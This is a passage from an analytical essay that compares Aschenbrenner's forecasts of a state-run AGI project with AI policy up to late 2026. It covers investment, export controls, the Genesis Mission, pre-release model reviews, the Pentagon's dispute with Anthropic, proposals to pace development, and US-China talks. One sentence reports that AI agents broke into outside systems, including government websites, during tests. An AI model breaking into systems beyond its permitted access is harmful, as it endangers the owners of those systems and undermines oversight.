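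Situational Awareness forecasts that The Project will be underway "by late 26/27/28", so the merger, the funding and the relocation could still happen on time. Nobody has reported preparations for any of them. Relocating several hundred well-known researchers would be hard to hide, and METR's staff were still interviewing Anthropic's employees at the company in the autumn of 2026.

Investors, rather than governments, are supplying the trillions of dollars for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts American AI investment in 2026 at close to $600 billion and cites an estimate of about $7.5 trillion in additional spending worldwide from 2026 through 2030. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the yearly investment committed to OpenAI's data-center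 venture, Stargate, alone roughly matches the peak yearly cost of the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a share of the economy.

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to get involved partly because the sums would be so large. That reason doesn't apply while private investors supply the money. Their funding may not last, since earlier investment booms, from American canals in the 1830s to internet companies in the 1990s, often ended in sharp corrections. After a crash, the government could rescue AI companies, as it rescued General Motors in 2009, and would then own part of the industry for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion.

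The forecast of a coalition has been the least accurate. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025 and treated allies' AI policies as bargaining points in trade talks. In November 2025 it authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the UAE. Other countries also have reasons not to join a coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can work together to preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology, which is nearly the opposite of joining an American-led project.

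The United States has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026, officials began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. But a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for the advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Overseas data centers had let Chinese labs use American chips without importing them.

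Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about chips and electricity held up much better than his political ones. Dubach attributes this to spending and power use following fairly steady trends, while coalitions depend on elections and individual leaders. That is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair because many of the political forecasts were not yet due. Dubach's evidence also stops on May 21, 2026, three weeks before the most forceful federal action against an AI company so far.

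### Land, permits and the Genesis Mission

In February 2025, Axios described a government that wanted to beat China but meant to regulate AI very lightly. The government's first large contribution was land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centers. The Trump administration kept the idea, and the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April and chose four in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Private companies would build and run the new data centers at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

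The AI Action Plan of July 2025 follows the same approach and includes no program to build AGI. Most of its measures make it easier for companies to build data centers, get permits and sell American technology abroad. Two look more like preparations for a state project. One calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work. The other would have the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements could give the government something close to the commission's "DX" rating when needed, without a permanent program.

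The Genesis Mission was closer to the forecast in how the government described it. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025 calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data, train AI models on scientific data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. By the end of the year, the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

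Unlike The Project, the mission applies AI to science and leaves the development of the most advanced models to companies. The Energy Department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a century of technological progress in a few years. A government can evidently compare a program to the Manhattan Project without believing that AI is about to speed up that much.

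A July 2026 report to the president by the White House science adviser gives some reasons for leaving companies in charge. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, writes that American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and universities spend together. The report expects AI to transform research, but warns that institutions built for the last century will slow even the most capable models, and that people will still have to build instruments and prototypes. It argues for faster science, with the government hosting companies and buying from them. Its remedies include opening federal laboratories to industry and removing rules that prevent companies from experimenting.

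### The commission moves on to quantum computing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had asked for an AGI Manhattan Project a year earlier, did not publicly repeat the request in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The report makes 28 recommendations and highlights ten. Its AI proposals include tracking devices for advanced chips and a rule that China may rent time on the best chips through the cloud but not buy them. One of the ten highlighted recommendations, on technological competition with China, is classified, so the commission could have repeated the request there.

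The report's main national goal is now "Quantum First", which aims for quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in code-breaking, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. The reasoning resembles the commission's 2024 case for AGI. The commission argues that moving first could have irreversible strategic consequences. It also "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its most advanced work. The commission labels this as an assumption, which it did not do for AGI. But if a country assumes its rival is hiding a program, a lack of evidence will never reassure it, so the assumption could justify almost any amount of spending.

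The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program, was by then the commission's vice chair. One chapter covers China's efforts to control AI technology from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's recommendations include independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses. Companies that export advanced chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program.

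### Control over private models

The government's approach changed in June 2026. An executive order that month set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials can examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

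Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues persuasively that these measures amount to licensing in practice. Under a licensing system, a company has to show its product to officials before release, and officials can keep it off the market. The framework provides for officials to see models before release, and the action against Anthropic showed that the government can keep a model off the market. After that action, few companies would treat a request to delay a release as optional.

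But the government has acquired much of a regulator's power without most of the duties that come with it. A licensing law would normally specify what companies have to prove and how they can appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials are testing for dangerous abilities or using the reviews for some other purpose, such as rewarding friendly companies.

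Aschenbrenner expected companies to agree "voluntarily" under pressure, and in June they did. He also expected the government to move suddenly after a long period of inactivity, and it went from light regulation to forcing two products off the market in about 16 months. So far, he has been wrong about what the state would want. Cheng had argued that Washington would prefer controlling certain uses of AI to owning the companies, and the June measures fit that prediction better.

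Reviews of this kind also fit slow progress better than fast progress. A 30-day review sets a company back 30 days at the pace of research before AI sped it up. If progress were ten times as fast, the same review would set it back the equivalent of ten months, and the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable would equal about six months. Officials would be under much more pressure to approve models quickly, and companies would have more reason to keep their best models for internal research, where a review before public release would not slow an intelligence explosion.

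The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who decides how the military uses AI. Dubach notes that Anthropic had a $200 million defense contract and that Claude was the first AI model authorized for classified networks. Anthropic then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

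Courts have disagreed about the designations of Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

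The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is probably the closest official argument so far to the case for The Project. Every private lab can influence its models, so a military that can't tolerate this would eventually need models it controls itself. But the Pentagon tried to stop relying on Anthropic rather than take it over. Switching is easy while other companies are willing to sell it comparable models.

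The case also complicates Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. He wanted elected officials to control the most powerful AI because he trusted government institutions to restrain them. In this dispute, the company wanted limits on surveillance and weapons, and the government wanted none. Someone who agrees that a chief executive should not set military policy can still worry about what a government would do with superintelligence if no private company could refuse its demands.

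### Speed as a reason to slow down

In 2024, the prospect of rapid acceleration was mainly an argument for building AGI faster under state control. By 2026, many people building AI were citing that prospect to ask the state to slow them down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

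The subject reached the wider public in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI promised to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models. AI companies also disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

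Aschenbrenner had expected an incident of this sort, an AI hacking important systems by itself, to push Washington toward The Project. Instead, on September 29, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

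Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposals would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training runs. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period directly targets the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but its effect depends on what counts as "much stronger". If the law required a 90-day wait after every tenfold gain in efficiency, a lab could still make about four such gains a year, eight times the old rate of half an order of magnitude a year. With a 60-day wait, it could make six, more than the five that Aschenbrenner predicted. The real limits would be lower, because the lab would have to work with its older models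 during each wait. If the wait applied after each threefold gain, the limits would fall by about half. Without a strict definition, the law would have to rely mostly on the power to block training runs.

Aschenbrenner rejected regulation because officials could not keep up with an intelligence explosion. Amodei's plan would limit AI development to a pace officials can match. This answers much of the objection, but only if Congress has the rules in force before the acceleration becomes extreme.

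David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies want rules they can afford and new competitors can't. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators could well have that effect if they applied to small developers. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would delay the companies with the strongest models and give their competitors time to catch up. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine which companies each rule would cover, but it doesn't show that Amodei's concern about speed is insincere.

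Congress has not decided what role the government should play in AI development. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission to work that out, with some measures, such as independent reviewers inside the labs, starting right away. One precedent, the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, took about 20 months to report. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice its old pace, 20 months would bring more than three years' worth of AI development at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would bring almost 17 years' worth, and the commission's findings could be badly out of date when it reported. Baird is right to want the most urgent steps taken before any such commission finishes.

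### New calls for public ownership

People are still calling for nationalization, but often for reasons that have little to do with beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" should not control. Ackerman objects to an Anthropic-drafted bill that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permitting harm up to those limits. A more charitable reading is that the figures only determine when a special power applies, and that other laws would still cover smaller harms.

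Ackerman's case doesn't depend on rapid acceleration, so a failed forecast would weaken it less than Aschenbrenner's. The public can't see inside the labs, so it can't tell whether their warnings of catastrophe are honest or meant to raise the companies' value before they sell shares. Ackerman thinks the owners are untrustworthy either way. But if AI is a financial bubble, taxpayers would be buying the companies just before their value collapsed, unless the government took them without full payment.

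A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would move partway toward a government-led project. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would require certain AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a public fund, which would pay citizens as it grew. The government would receive voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any decision that needs a shareholder majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own. The companies could challenge the law as unconstitutional.

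President Trump has also reportedly discussed public stakes in AI companies with people in the industry, but no details were public as of July 2026. The idea is consistent with his administration's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and its "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Stakes like these would move the government along the scale of ownership that Cheng and Katzke described. They would lead to The Project only if the government used them to merge the labs or direct their research, but the Senate bill is designed mainly to share wealth.

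### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, well before either country had won the race that Aschenbrenner described, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

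Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

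The timing is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommended than to Aschenbrenner's plan, which was to offer China a deal once China had clearly lost. An incident channel could be useful even without further agreements, because each government could use it to ask about a failed training run or a runaway AI agent before assuming an attack. But neither country has agreed to count its chips or admit inspectors, so each would still have to take the other's word that it was holding back.
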